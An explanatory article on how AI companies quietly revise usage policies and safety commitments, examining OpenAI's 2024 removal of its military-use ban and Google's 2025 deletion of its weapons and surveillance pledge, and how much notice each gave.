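# Unannounced Revisions of AI Usage Policies and Safety Commitments: When Is a Quiet Edit Deceptive?

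## What counts as an unannounced revision of a safety promise?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence publish rules and promises about their models, the trained systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Some rules prohibit customers from using a model in certain ways. The promises concern the company's own conduct, such as kinds of technology it will not build or tests it will run before a release. The companies write these texts themselves, post them on their websites and change them when they see fit, sometimes every few weeks. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, issued five versions of its main safety document between February and July 2026, according to the version list in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

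A revision is unannounced when a company changes what a commitment requires and does not identify that change in anything it publishes about the revision. This can happen even when the company gives notice of a revision, as OpenAI and Google both did. In January 2024 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, dropped a ban on "military and warfare" uses. The Intercept reported the change, and The Verge relayed the report in *OpenAI is softening its stance on military use*, but OpenAI's changelog entry for that month is about clearer guidance and does not mention the ban's removal. In February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, and did not mention the pledge in *Responsible AI*, the blog post that accompanied the update.

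Such cases raise the questions of whether the revision misleads people who still believe the earlier version and, if so, what notice would prevent that. A company that reserved the right to change its rules can fairly reply that it broke no promise by changing them. But someone who read the old page and had no reason to check it again now believes something false, and the company could have corrected that belief with a one-sentence notice.

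### Three kinds of document

A usage policy is a company's set of rules for what customers may do with its models. In OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, one list begins "you cannot use our services for" and includes weapons development, real-money gambling and much else. "You" is the customer, whether a person using ChatGPT or a firm building a product on OpenAI's models. OpenAI writes and enforces the rules, and nothing in that list restricts OpenAI itself. Outsiders still read such a ban as a fact about the company, with some reason, because a company that forbids a use is also announcing that it will turn away that kind of business.

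AI principles are a company's public statement of what it will and will not itself build or pursue. Google published its own in 2018, promising that "we will not design or deploy AI" in four areas: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and anything whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. The promise binds only Google, so no customer could break it. Google made it to the public and to its own staff, since it called the principles concrete standards that would govern research and product development.

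A safety framework is a developer's published plan for testing its models for catastrophic risk and acting on the results. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a research organisation that helped originate the idea, surveyed twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most of the promises in them are conditional. The developer names a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and promises to test for it and to add safeguards or hold the model back if the tests show that the model has it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarises the company's framework as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Like AI principles,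 a framework restricts the company that wrote it. Its readers include regulators, rival developers and the employees who have to carry it out.

The line between usage rules and safety promises is not always clear. OpenAI's October 2026 update folded its national security principles into its usage policy, which now contains both rules for customers and statements about which government work OpenAI supports. It is therefore safer to classify each clause separately, according to whose conduct it restricts.

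Companies reserve the right to revise all three kinds of document. One paragraph of OpenAI's usage policy is headed "We update as we learn". Google ended the list of excluded areas in its *AI Principles* by warning that the list might evolve. Anthropic calls its framework a living document, and METR found provisions on updating in all twelve of the frameworks it surveyed. These companies therefore did not promise never to revise, but readers may not have realized this. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, pointed out in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that Anthropic had always been able to revise its framework and had flagged circumstances in which it might drop key commitments. He conceded, however, that it had been easy to get the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast".

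### Revising, breaking, not enforcing, lapsing

*Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026), a study of successive versions of the safety frameworks, counts a change as material if it alters at least one of six things: the scope of the commitment, its threshold or trigger, who has to act, how strong the obligation is, how much the company must disclose, or what follows from a given result. Changing "we will test" to "we may test" is material because it weakens the obligation. Fixing a typo or rewording a sentence without changing its force is not. Zhu also treats dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" as material, reasoning that the list guaranteed coverage of everything it named, but dropping an item from a list of mere examples leaves the rule unchanged.

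A company breaches a commitment when its conduct departs from the text in force. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its framework, and the October 2024 entry contains both a breach and a revision. Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest round of model evaluations three days after the three-month interval in its policy ended. It called the definition of the interval ambiguous, judged the risk from the delay to be minimal, and lengthened the interval to six months in the new version. Finishing late was a small breach, and lengthening the interval was a revision. Under the revised policy, the same timing would have been compliant, so somebody who checks a company's conduct only against its current text will miss a breach of this kind. The public knows about this one because Anthropic disclosed it.

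A company can also revise a promise to avoid a breach it sees coming. The governance research centre GovAI argued in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the February 2026 rewrite, that it is on balance better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company will not follow in practice. That is a good argument for revising, but not for revising quietly, because a revision is more honest only to readers who find out about it.

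Non-enforcement mostly concerns usage policies, because those are rules a company enforces against others. OpenAI warns that customers who break its rules "may" lose access. If a customer ran a casino on OpenAI's models and OpenAI did nothing, the wording of the gambling ban would not change, but someone who read it would be wrong about what OpenAI allows in practice. Exceptions are a harder case. OpenAI's policy discloses that the company may exempt specific partners from certain restrictions case by case, though it does not list them there. An exempted partner breaks no rule and OpenAI edits no text, yet the restriction now covers less than its wording suggests.

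A commitment lapses when it ends on its own terms. In version 3.4 of its framework, Anthropic commits to delaying development as needed if it has or will soon have a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The duty to delay lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Once Anthropic stops believing that, the duty ends without an edit to the page or a date that an outsider could look up. A company can also end a commitment by fulfilling it, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it launched a set of planned security research projects and replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals.

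A company can also remove the text of a promise while still intending to keep it, which is the reverse of a lapse. In March 2025, People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) relayed a finding by The Midas Project, a nonprofit that logs edits to AI companies' policies, that Anthropic had taken down the voluntary commitments it made to the Biden administration in 2023. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the company still intended to honour them. If so, Anthropic had changed its website but not its commitments, though nobody could have known that from the website. Removing the text is evidence, but not proof, that a company has withdrawn a promise, and the evidence is fairly strong when the company published the promise nowhere else.

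### Five levels of notice

A company's revision account is whatever it publishes to tell readers what changed, such as a changelog, a blog post or a marked-up copy. Press reports and remarks employees make in a personal capacity do not count. Revision accounts vary greatly in how much readers can learn from them.

Suppose a company called Larkfield sells access to a language model, and its usage policy bans customers from using the model to impersonate real people, screen applicants for rented housing, or write malicious software. Citing the housing ban, a tenants' association has told its members that letting agents cannot be running their applications through Larkfield's model. On 1 June, Larkfield deletes the housing ban from its policy.

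| Level of notice | What Larkfield publishes alongside the new policy | What the tenants' association can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| No account | Nothing | Nothing; the page now lists two bans |
| General notice | "We have updated our usage policy to make it easier to follow." | Something changed on 1 June |
| Class of change named | "We have revised our rules on housing." | Where to look, but not whether the rules became stricter or looser |
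| Itemised changelog | "Removed: the ban on screening applicants for rented housing." | Which rule changed, and in which direction |
| Redline | The old policy with the housing line struck through and every other edit marked | The exact words that went, among all the trivial edits |

Companies have used every one of these levels of notice. Zhu found no account of any kind for four successive revisions of the framework of xAI, the developer of the Grok models. A bare date is a general notice. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), by Flynn, King and Dragan of Google DeepMind, has "Updated April 17, 2026" near the top, so a reader learns that something changed and when. (The framework document itself contains an itemised list for that revision, so the level of notice can depend on where the reader looks.) Microsoft's framework once provided for a discussion every six months of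 how to improve it, and now provides for one at least every twelve. In its changelog, Microsoft described this as "adjusting" the cadence, which identifies the kind of change but not its direction. Meta was more explicit, recording in its changelog that its measure for high-risk models had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Anthropic has published a redline with every revision from version 2.2 onward except the largest, version 3.0.

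The Microsoft case shows why notice should be judged separately for each change, not for the company's account as a whole. Microsoft published an itemised changelog, but from one item, readers could learn only that a number had changed. A useful test from Zhu is whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that a particular commitment had changed and in which direction. A long blog post can pass this test for one change and fail it for a dozen others.

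Telling readers what changed is also separate from telling them why. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Galizzi and colleagues, 2025) reports that some commitments appear to have weakened over time without clear justification. A company could answer that criticism by explaining its new approach and still leave half the altered commitments unlisted. Larkfield could also log the deleted ban without ever explaining it. A gap in either kind of account doesn't show motive. Zhu uses "silent" only to describe what can be observed in the public record, which is sensible because a changelog looks the same whether an employee forgot a line or hid it.

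### Why deletions are harder to see than additions

If Larkfield had added a ban on 1 June, anyone who opened the page afterwards could have read it, even if they didn't know it was new. A deleted ban leaves no trace on the page. The two remaining bans look like a complete list, so a newcomer has no reason to suspect there was a third.

Google's AI principles are a real example. The later page, *Our AI Principles*, has three headings about innovation, responsibility and collaboration. It doesn't list excluded applications or indicate that the company ever had such a list. Love, Solon and Alba (2025), in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, could report what had been removed because Bloomberg had seen screenshots of the old page.

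The deletion can be much smaller than a section. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a framework file with changed text under the same version label. Most of the differences were trivial, but Meta's replacement file of March 2025 omitted the words "match or" from the statement of scope. The framework had applied to models that match or exceed the most capable ones available, and it now applied only to those that exceed them. Because both files were labelled version 1.1, two people could correctly cite that version and still disagree about which models Meta had promised to assess.

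Companies also have more reason to announce a new ban than a deleted one, at least for usage policies. A company that adds a ban has to tell its customers, since it can hardly enforce a rule they don't know about. When it deletes a ban, customers who carry on as before break no rule, and those who wanted the forbidden use have no cause to complain. People like Larkfield's tenants lose out, but they are seldom customers, and the company has no routine way to reach them. Among the safety frameworks, Zhu could compare 31 removed commitments with the developer's own account, which failed to identify the removal in 23 cases.

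Readers can check what changed only if someone kept the earlier text. Sometimes the company keeps it online, as OpenAI does by linking to the previous version from the top of its usage policy, and as Anthropic does with earlier versions of its framework. Sometimes a business partner has a copy. The documentation site of Databricks, a data-software company, holds one of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025). Zhu had to take fourteen files from the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of saved web pages. Even a good changelog is much less useful without the earlier text. Anthropic publishes a second document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, with an itemised changelog covering four versions, but it has withdrawn the three earlier versions from the portal that hosts the document, so readers cannot check the changelog against them.

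## What did OpenAI tell the public when it removed its ban on military use?

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy was mainly a list of disallowed uses. The February 2023 version had fourteen categories, from malware to adult content, and a note that the policies "may change". One category, "activity that has high risk of physical harm", included "weapons development" and "military and warfare". *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), a study in which language models made decisions for rival nations in a simulated wargame, reproduces that part of the list in an appendix.

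The rewritten policy replaced most of that list with a few broad rules. One of them told users not to "harm yourself or others". *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) quotes the rule in full. The rule's examples are promoting suicide or self-harm, developing or using weapons, injuring others or destroying property, and breaching the security of a system without authorisation. The rule does not contain the words "military" or "warfare".

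So the weapons ban survived, and even grew a little, since it now named the use of weapons as well as their development. The ban on military activity as such disappeared. Under the old wording, a navy clerk who asked ChatGPT to tidy up a purchase order was breaking the rules, at least if "military" meant what it usually means. Under the new wording the clerk was not. Applying both texts literally to some typical uses gives this:

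| Use | Before 10 January 2024 | From 10 January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a weapon | Banned | Banned |
| Operating a weapon | Banned, as warfare | Banned by name |
| Routine paperwork for an army | Banned | Permitted |
| Building defensive cybersecurity tools with a military agency | Banned on a literal reading; OpenAI later called it unclear | Permitted |
| Interpreting satellite images for an agency that supports combat | Banned | Unclear |
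| Planning supplies for a combat operation | Banned | Unclear |

The edit mattered most for the last two rows. In The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*, Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of military technology, said the new wording could let OpenAI support a military's operational infrastructure as long as nobody used its models to develop weapons in a narrow sense. She thought it would be disingenuous to contribute to a warfighting platform while denying any involvement with weapons, because command and control systems are part of what makes a weapon work.

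### The changelog entry

OpenAI's changelog entry for 10 January 2024 reads, in full, "We've updated our Usage Policies to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance." An accompanying blog post, which The Independent quoted, said much the same but called the policies "more readable". Neither notice mentions the military or indicates that OpenAI had removed a rule. Someone who relied on the ban and read both notices would have had no reason to check the policy.

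OpenAI had sometimes described specific changes in the same changelog before. Its entry for November 2022 begins "We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI", and an entry from February 2021 specifies that it concerns generators of tweets and Instagram posts. Other early entries are as vague as the 2024 one ("Refactored into 'App Review'"), so the practice was not consistent. OpenAI could say that nobody expects much detail from a changelog, but an entry beginning "We no longer prohibit military uses" would have fitted easily.

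### What the company said when asked

The Intercept published its report on Friday 12 January, two days after the edit. Palazzolo wrote in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, a newsletter from the technology outlet The Information, that the change had mostly gone unnoticed until then. The Intercept already had the old wording because it had quoted the ban in an article eight months earlier.

OpenAI first explained the change in an email from a spokesperson, Niko Felix, to The Intercept. He wrote that the company had wanted "a set of universal principles that are both easy to remember and apply", since everyday users could now build custom versions of ChatGPT. He described "Don't harm others" as broad but easy to grasp. When The Intercept asked whether the harm rule covered all military use, Felix declined to say. He replied that nobody, including the military, could use the technology for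 the examples listed in the rule, such as developing weapons or injuring people.

In a later email, Felix gave a second reason, which was that OpenAI wanted to pursue some "national security use cases that align with our mission". He cited cybersecurity tools that the company planned to create with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The goal of the update, he wrote, was "to provide clarity and the ability to have these discussions". Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*, updated on 14 January, has a fuller version of the statement, in which OpenAI said that it was already working with DARPA and that it had been unclear whether the word "military" in the old policy allowed such projects.

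Two days later Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, was blunter in an interview at Davos, which Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024). She said the company had previously had "what was essentially a blanket prohibition on military", which many people thought ruled out work they considered worthwhile. She also mentioned early talks with the US government about preventing veteran suicide. A spokesperson had already told CNBC, in a story that NBC San Diego carried, that the change was meant to provide clarity and to allow the military uses the company agreed with.

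### Was it a rewrite for clarity?

Several facts support OpenAI's first explanation. The company rewrote the whole page, and The Intercept found many other substantial changes in language and formatting. Had OpenAI wanted only to allow military use, it could have deleted three words and left the other thirteen categories alone. It also kept a weapons ban, which a company simply clearing the way for defence contracts might have preferred to drop. The old rule also covered work that few of its supporters would have wanted to stop. DARPA's project, announced in 2023, was a public competition to build software that finds and repairs security flaws, and Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were helping with it too. If DARPA counted as military, OpenAI's policy, read literally, barred the company's models from a contest to protect hospitals and power grids.

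OpenAI's second explanation makes the clarity defence hard to sustain because it was about permission. A company gets "the ability to have these discussions" with the Pentagon by lifting a ban, not by making a page easier to read. The Washington Times (2024) reported that OpenAI had rewritten its rules so that its Defense Department work could proceed, amid confusion about whether that work broke them. Makanju's account weakens the defence further, because she described the old rule as a blanket prohibition, which is about as clear as a rule can be, and objected that it prohibited too much.

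The new rule was also clearer only for some uses. It plainly allowed cybersecurity tools and army paperwork, which had been in doubt under the old rule. But the old rule had clearly banned systems that help plan an air campaign, and the new one left their status unclear, as Felix's refusal to interpret it confirmed. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about the risks of military use, told The Intercept that the old text plainly disallowed warfare while the new one emphasised flexibility and compliance with the law. Because much of warfare is lawful, requiring compliance with the law does not by itself rule it out.

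OpenAI probably did rewrite the page partly for clarity, but that does not explain why it removed this ban. The best evidence is that OpenAI itself gave the other reason within days of being asked. It is unclear from the public record whether the writer of the changelog entry meant to keep the removal quiet or was just summarising a long rewrite in one line. Either way, the entry was true but left out the most important change, so it may be a half-truth.

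It is less certain how much the old ban limited military use in practice. The Intercept's *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023), published while the ban was in force, reported that an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US military and spy agencies, hoped to use technology like ChatGPT to help its analysts. The Intercept asked OpenAI whether it would allow this. Sam Altman, the chief executive, passed the question to a spokesperson, who would not comment on the official's remarks. Asked how OpenAI would enforce the policy in such a case, the spokesperson sent a link to the policy. The policy committed the company to very little, since OpenAI "may" ask a customer to make changes and "may" suspend an account. In January 2024 The Intercept looked through the customised chatbots on OpenAI's platform and found signs that US military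 personnel were already using them to speed up paperwork.

That weakens one complaint about the edit, because readers who believed that OpenAI kept its technology away from armed forces may already have been wrong before 10 January. But until then they could hold the company to a published rule, and a journalist could ask why OpenAI was not enforcing it. After the edit, that question no longer made sense for most military work.

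### From DARPA to the Department of War

The work that followed was at first modest and fairly open. In an October 2024 statement on national security, OpenAI (2024) described the DARPA project and a research partnership with Los Alamos National Laboratory, and said that two internal teams reviewed each proposed use. It suggested logistics, translation and the study of civilian harm as future work. Its models were also reaching defence agencies through other companies. Fortune (2024) reported that GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models, was central to a partnership in which Microsoft and the data-analysis company Palantir offered AI services to US defence and intelligence agencies in classified settings.

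In June 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. OpenAI's announcement (2025) discussed administrative operations, such as health care for service members and their families, as well as cyber defence. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) reported that the contract covered frontline warfighting as well as back-office functions. An OpenAI official told the outlet that the usage policies still prohibited the development or use of weapons. Suchman had foreseen this combination of a warfighting contract and a weapons ban eighteen months earlier.

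OpenAI rewrote its usage policy again that October. The new text prohibited use for "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval" and extended the weapons prohibition to cover procurement. In its changelog entry for this version, OpenAI referred to "a universal set of policies across OpenAI products and services" but did not mention national security.

The approval rule did not delay the Pentagon for long. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to offer ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the military insisted on "all lawful uses", which meant that OpenAI could not impose its own restrictions by contract. The public weapons ban would therefore not bind the military contractually, although the military was to get the same ChatGPT as everyone else, which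 could still refuse some requests. Fortune (2026) reported ChatGPT's addition to the platform at the end of August.

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI reached a larger agreement, for classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, sets out three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons systems, and no high-stakes automated decisions. The contract language on the same page is weaker than the second red line. It permits "all lawful purposes" and rules out independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. OpenAI answered that the contract refers to those laws and policies as they stood at signing, so a later change could not loosen it. The company also said it would run the models in the cloud, with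 its own safeguards and cleared staff, and argued that fully autonomous weapons would need models running on the device.

Altman soon conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" (Nolan, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, 2026). On 2 March OpenAI added a limit on surveillance of people in the United States. It put a dated note at the top of the page, explained what the addition did and printed the new clauses word for word. OpenAI clearly knew how to explain a revision well when it was adding a restriction that critics had asked for.

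Outsiders have had more trouble checking the rest of the agreement. The Intercept (2026) complained in March that OpenAI had released only snippets of it. In September, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) described a document obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon both replied that this was a rejected draft and that the signed contract has no such clause. A government lawyer had first confirmed that the document was the final version, then withdrew the confirmation. Neither side gave The Intercept the full contract, which would have settled the matter. The rules that matter for a customer this important may be in a document the public cannot read, in which case even a perfect changelog for the usage policy would leave out much of OpenAI's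 military policy.

OpenAI set out its general position on 8 July, in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) and a separate statement of principles. In the principles, OpenAI openly describes "an evolution in our approach". It will not support mass domestic surveillance, the use of force without appropriate human judgment, or attempts to evade the law or oversight. But it does not categorically exclude "offensive and defensive military operations", and it may approve uses related to targeting after closer scrutiny. A human does not have to approve each action a system takes, provided that people make informed decisions about the conditions of its use, such as the type of target and where and when it may operate. OpenAI said the red lines it had announced in February were consistent with this position. They are consistent with the contract's conditional wording,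 but a reader who remembered only "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" would have expected something stricter.

### The revision of October 2026

OpenAI added these principles to its usage policy in a revision posted on 21 October 2026 and effective 20 November. The changelog entry is far more informative than the one from 2024. In it, OpenAI lists restrictions on using its models to train other models, protections for children and teenagers, requirements for high-stakes uses, and approval requirements for companies that resell access to the models. OpenAI also says that the policy now incorporates the national security principles and requires approval for national security and law enforcement uses, so a reader concerned about military use would at least have known to check the policy.

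They would also have had time to do so. In 2024 OpenAI dated its entry to the day the text changed. In 2026 customers had thirty days, and *We're updating our Usage Policies* (2026), an article in OpenAI's help centre, summarised the changes and confirmed that the old version still applied in the meantime. After the change took effect, *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) kept the summary available and directed readers to the previous version. The policy page also has a form for requesting updates, as it did in October 2025. OpenAI had posted the October 2025 policy almost four weeks early, since a copy printed on 3 October bears the effective date of 29 October.

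The better entry still left out part of what changed between the October 2025 text and the new policy. OpenAI often used the verb "clarify" to announce changes in it, much as it promised "clearer" policies in the 2024 entry, and the word again covers changes of substance. The old rule on high-stakes uses restricted the automation of "decisions" without human review. The new one restricts the automation of "actions", a wider category that includes transactions and submissions. The old rule on professional advice prohibited providing tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional, and the new one prohibits building or offering AI tools that give such advice to others. No item in the entry mentions professional advice.

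The policy now lets OpenAI exempt partners from its restrictions case by case, and gives national security as its example. The October 2025 text had no similar provision. Of the changes missing from the changelog and the help-centre summaries, this one bears most on military use. They mention approval requirements, which sound like an extra hurdle for customers, but not that OpenAI can now approve uses the policy otherwise forbids. The list of prohibited uses still includes "weapons development, procurement, or use", but OpenAI does not specify which restrictions it may waive, so a reader cannot tell whether that ban is one of them.

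## What did Google tell the public when it dropped its weapons and surveillance pledge?

Google's pledge restricted the company itself, unlike OpenAI's ban on military use, and it followed objections from Google's own employees to military work. In 2018 Google was supplying AI to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. Kelleher reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that thousands of employees signed a petition that April asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the partnership, and that dozens resigned the following month. Google then confirmed that it would not renew the contract. Days later, on 7 June, Pichai announced the company's AI principles, according to an Associated Press story carried by Daily Sabah, *Google rules out using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2018).

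Pichai's post on Google's blog gave seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias, and then a list headed "AI applications we will not pursue". It had four items:

1. Technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm. Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.
2. Weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury.
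3. Tools for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".
4. Anything meant for a purpose that conflicts with international law or human rights.

The pledge still allowed military work. Directly below the list, Pichai wrote that Google would continue to work with governments and the military in many other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue. He ruled out surveillance only if it violated certain norms, which he did not specify. It is debatable whether the list excluded Project Maven. Software that labels objects in a video does not itself injure anyone, but it could "directly facilitate" injury if an air force uses the labels to choose targets.

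Pichai gave mixed signals about how long the pledge would last. He promised "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time", but he also called the principles the right foundation for the company. Engadget's *Google now thinks it's OK to use AI for weapons and surveillance* reports that he told staff he hoped they would stand "the test of time". Google warned more specifically on its separate principles page that the list itself might evolve, and repeated the warning in its *AI Principles 2023 Progress Update*. A careful reader therefore knew that the list could change, but "evolve" suggests adding or rewording an item, and few readers would have taken it to mean that Google might drop the whole list.

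Google continued to seek defence business while the pledge was in force. In 2021 it reportedly made an "aggressive" bid for a Pentagon cloud contract, according to Engadget. The same year, Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal to provide cloud services to Israeli public bodies. The contract barred both companies from denying services to particular government entities, as Breese reported in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (2026). A supplier that has given up the right to refuse particular agencies will find it hard to keep a promise about what its technology will not be used for.

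### The documents of 4 February 2025

The list was still on Google's principles page at the end of January 2025. By 4 February, Google had replaced it with three headings. Under the one on responsible development, Google promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align its work with users' goals, social responsibility, international law and human rights.

The main notice was a blog post by James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Its title, "Responsible AI: Our 2024 report and ongoing work", does not mention a change to the principles. Manyika and Hassabis discussed the company's annual responsibility report and a new version of Google DeepMind's safety framework before they turned to the principles. "We're updating our own AI Principles to focus on three core tenets",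 they wrote, which they listed as bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. They did not mention that the principles had contained four exclusions or that these were gone. They gave a bulleted list of what the new safety framework included, so they could have listed the changes to the principles in the same way.

Google also added a dated note, "We've made updates to our AI Principles", to the top of Pichai's 2018 post, with a link to the current page. Pichai's four exclusions remain below the note, and nothing marks them as withdrawn. This lets anyone compare the old promise with the new page without relying on an archive, but someone who finds the old post has to follow the link and notice that the exclusions are missing.

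Google published its annual *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) alongside the revision. In the foreword, Laurie Richardson, Google's vice president for trust and safety, wrote that the updated principles "reflect what we're learning as AI continues to advance rapidly". She did not mention the exclusions either.

Some of the old commitments survived in a different form:

| Exclusion in 2018 | Closest wording in February 2025 | Effect of the change |
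|---|---|---|
| Overall harm | Google will assess whether benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks" | Small, because the 2018 text already allowed this weighing |
| Weapons | None; companies and governments should create AI that "supports national security" | Google decides case by case instead of refusing |
| Surveillance violating international norms | None that is specific to surveillance | Only the general wording on law and human rights applies |
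| Purposes contrary to international law and human rights | Google's work will "stay consistent with" widely accepted principles of both | A ban became a statement of intent |

The weapons row has the most important change. Under the 2018 text, Google would not build a weapon, however great the benefits seemed. Since February 2025, Google's policy has been to weigh the benefits and risks of a proposed weapon as it would for any other project.

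### How reporters found the deletion

Journalists noticed the change the day the blog post appeared. Engadget credits The Washington Post with spotting it, while Maxwell Zeff credits Bloomberg in TechCrunch's *Google removes pledge to not use AI for weapons from website*. The deletion became public knowledge because reporters compared the new page with an old one, as they had with OpenAI's edit a year earlier.

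When Love and colleagues at Bloomberg asked about the change, a Google spokesperson sent them the blog post. Engadget and the news agency AFP got the same reply. AFP's story, published in Fortune as *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), pointed out that the post did not mention the promises. Nobody could learn from the post that the pledge had ever existed. OpenAI's spokesperson had at least written new answers to The Intercept's questions.

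### Was it a quiet change?

News outlets and critics disagreed about whether Google made the change quietly. VentureBeat's *Google drops AI weapons ban* describes it as "quietly implemented", and The Daily Beast's headline was *Google Quietly Lifts Ban on AI Use for Surveillance and Weapons*. The privacy group EPIC was just as critical and accused Google of breaking a promise, but it wrote in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that Google had "announced an overhaul". Both descriptions are accurate, because Google announced that it had revised the principles but not that it had deleted the pledge.

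Google was arguably reasonably open about the change. Two of its most senior executives signed the post and published it on the company's blog the same day. They wrote that democracies should lead in AI, that like-minded companies and governments should build AI that supports national security, and that Google would evaluate "specific work" by weighing benefits against risks. Anyone who knew the 2018 list well could have guessed that the weapons exclusion was at risk. OpenAI's changelog entry, which mentioned clearer guidance, had contained no such clue.

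But a clue helps only readers who already know what to look for. Google's post fails Zhu's test for the weapons and surveillance exclusions, because somebody who read only the post would not learn that either had gone. After presenting the new tenets, Manyika and Hassabis added that "of course" Google still had product policies and terms of use with "prohibitions like illegal use of our services". Those rules are for customers, but a reader who vaguely remembered that Google had prohibited something to do with weapons could easily have concluded that it still did.

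Three US senators, Edward Markey, Jeffrey Merkley and Peter Welch, complained about the omission in a letter to Pichai that Senator Markey's office (2025) published on 19 February. They wrote that the post "made no reference to the removal of these long-standing commitments" and came closest with a vague phrase about pursuing AI responsibly. They were right that the post didn't mention the removal, though its passage on national security came closer than the phrase they cited. They asked Google why it had removed the limits, whether it was already developing weapons or surveillance products, and whether it would consult workers and affected communities before doing anything that conflicted with the 2018 principles.

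Within ten days, Hassabis had discussed the change with a reporter, and Google's chief legal officer, Kent Walker, had defended it to staff. That counts against the idea that the company hoped nobody would ever notice, although the change was already widely known by then.

### Google's reasons, and whether they explain the deletion

Manyika and Hassabis gave several reasons for revising the principles. AI had become a general-purpose technology that billions of people used. The G7, the International Organization for Standardization and individual democracies had published common standards, so companies no longer had to invent their own. They also cited a global competition for AI leadership in an "increasingly complex geopolitical landscape".

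Wide use is a good reason to update the principles but a weak one for dropping this pledge. The test in the 2018 wording was a technology's principal purpose or implementation, and a general-purpose model's principal purpose is not to injure anyone. Google could therefore have sold such models widely, even to armies for office work, without breaking its promise. The common standards don't replace the pledge either. Google's example is a risk management framework from NIST, the US standards institute, which Google summarises as govern, map, measure and manage. Those steps can help a company run a project safely, but they don't specify which projects it should refuse.

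The last reason, geopolitics, is the only one that bears directly on weapons. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), Hassabis said that Western democratic values were under threat and that Google was "duty bound" to help where it was uniquely able to. He also argued that many suppliers, including Chinese ones, now offered capable models, so a refusal by Google would presumably prevent less than it once did. HR Grapevine (2025) reported that Walker made a similar case at the staff meeting. He told employees that "a lot has changed since 2018" and that he thought it was good for society that Google had a role in such conversations.

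The argument is serious, but Hassabis's examples don't fit it well. He talked about defending against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological attacks. Pichai had expressly allowed cybersecurity work with the military in 2018, and nothing on his list of excluded uses obviously ruled out biosecurity. Hassabis also told Axios he still thought there should be no lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. If Google wanted to do only what he described, it could have kept the weapons exclusion.

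Hassabis also denied any fundamental change, telling Axios that "Our values and our intent has not changed". He went further in April, when Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, asked whether he had compromised. "Nothing's changed about our principles", he replied, explaining that the benefits still had to outweigh the harm substantially and that respect for international law and human rights was "all still in there". His answer is roughly true of the first and fourth items on the 2018 list, but it ignores the items on weapons and surveillance, which people were asking about.

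Perrigo had reason to press Hassabis. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis had obtained a contractual promise that Google would not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. In 2018, he and more than 2,400 others in the field also signed a pledge not to work on autonomous weapons, as an opinion column in Business Standard recalled. Hassabis can say he still keeps that pledge, but the column's writer objected that his name was now on Google's justification for dropping its own.

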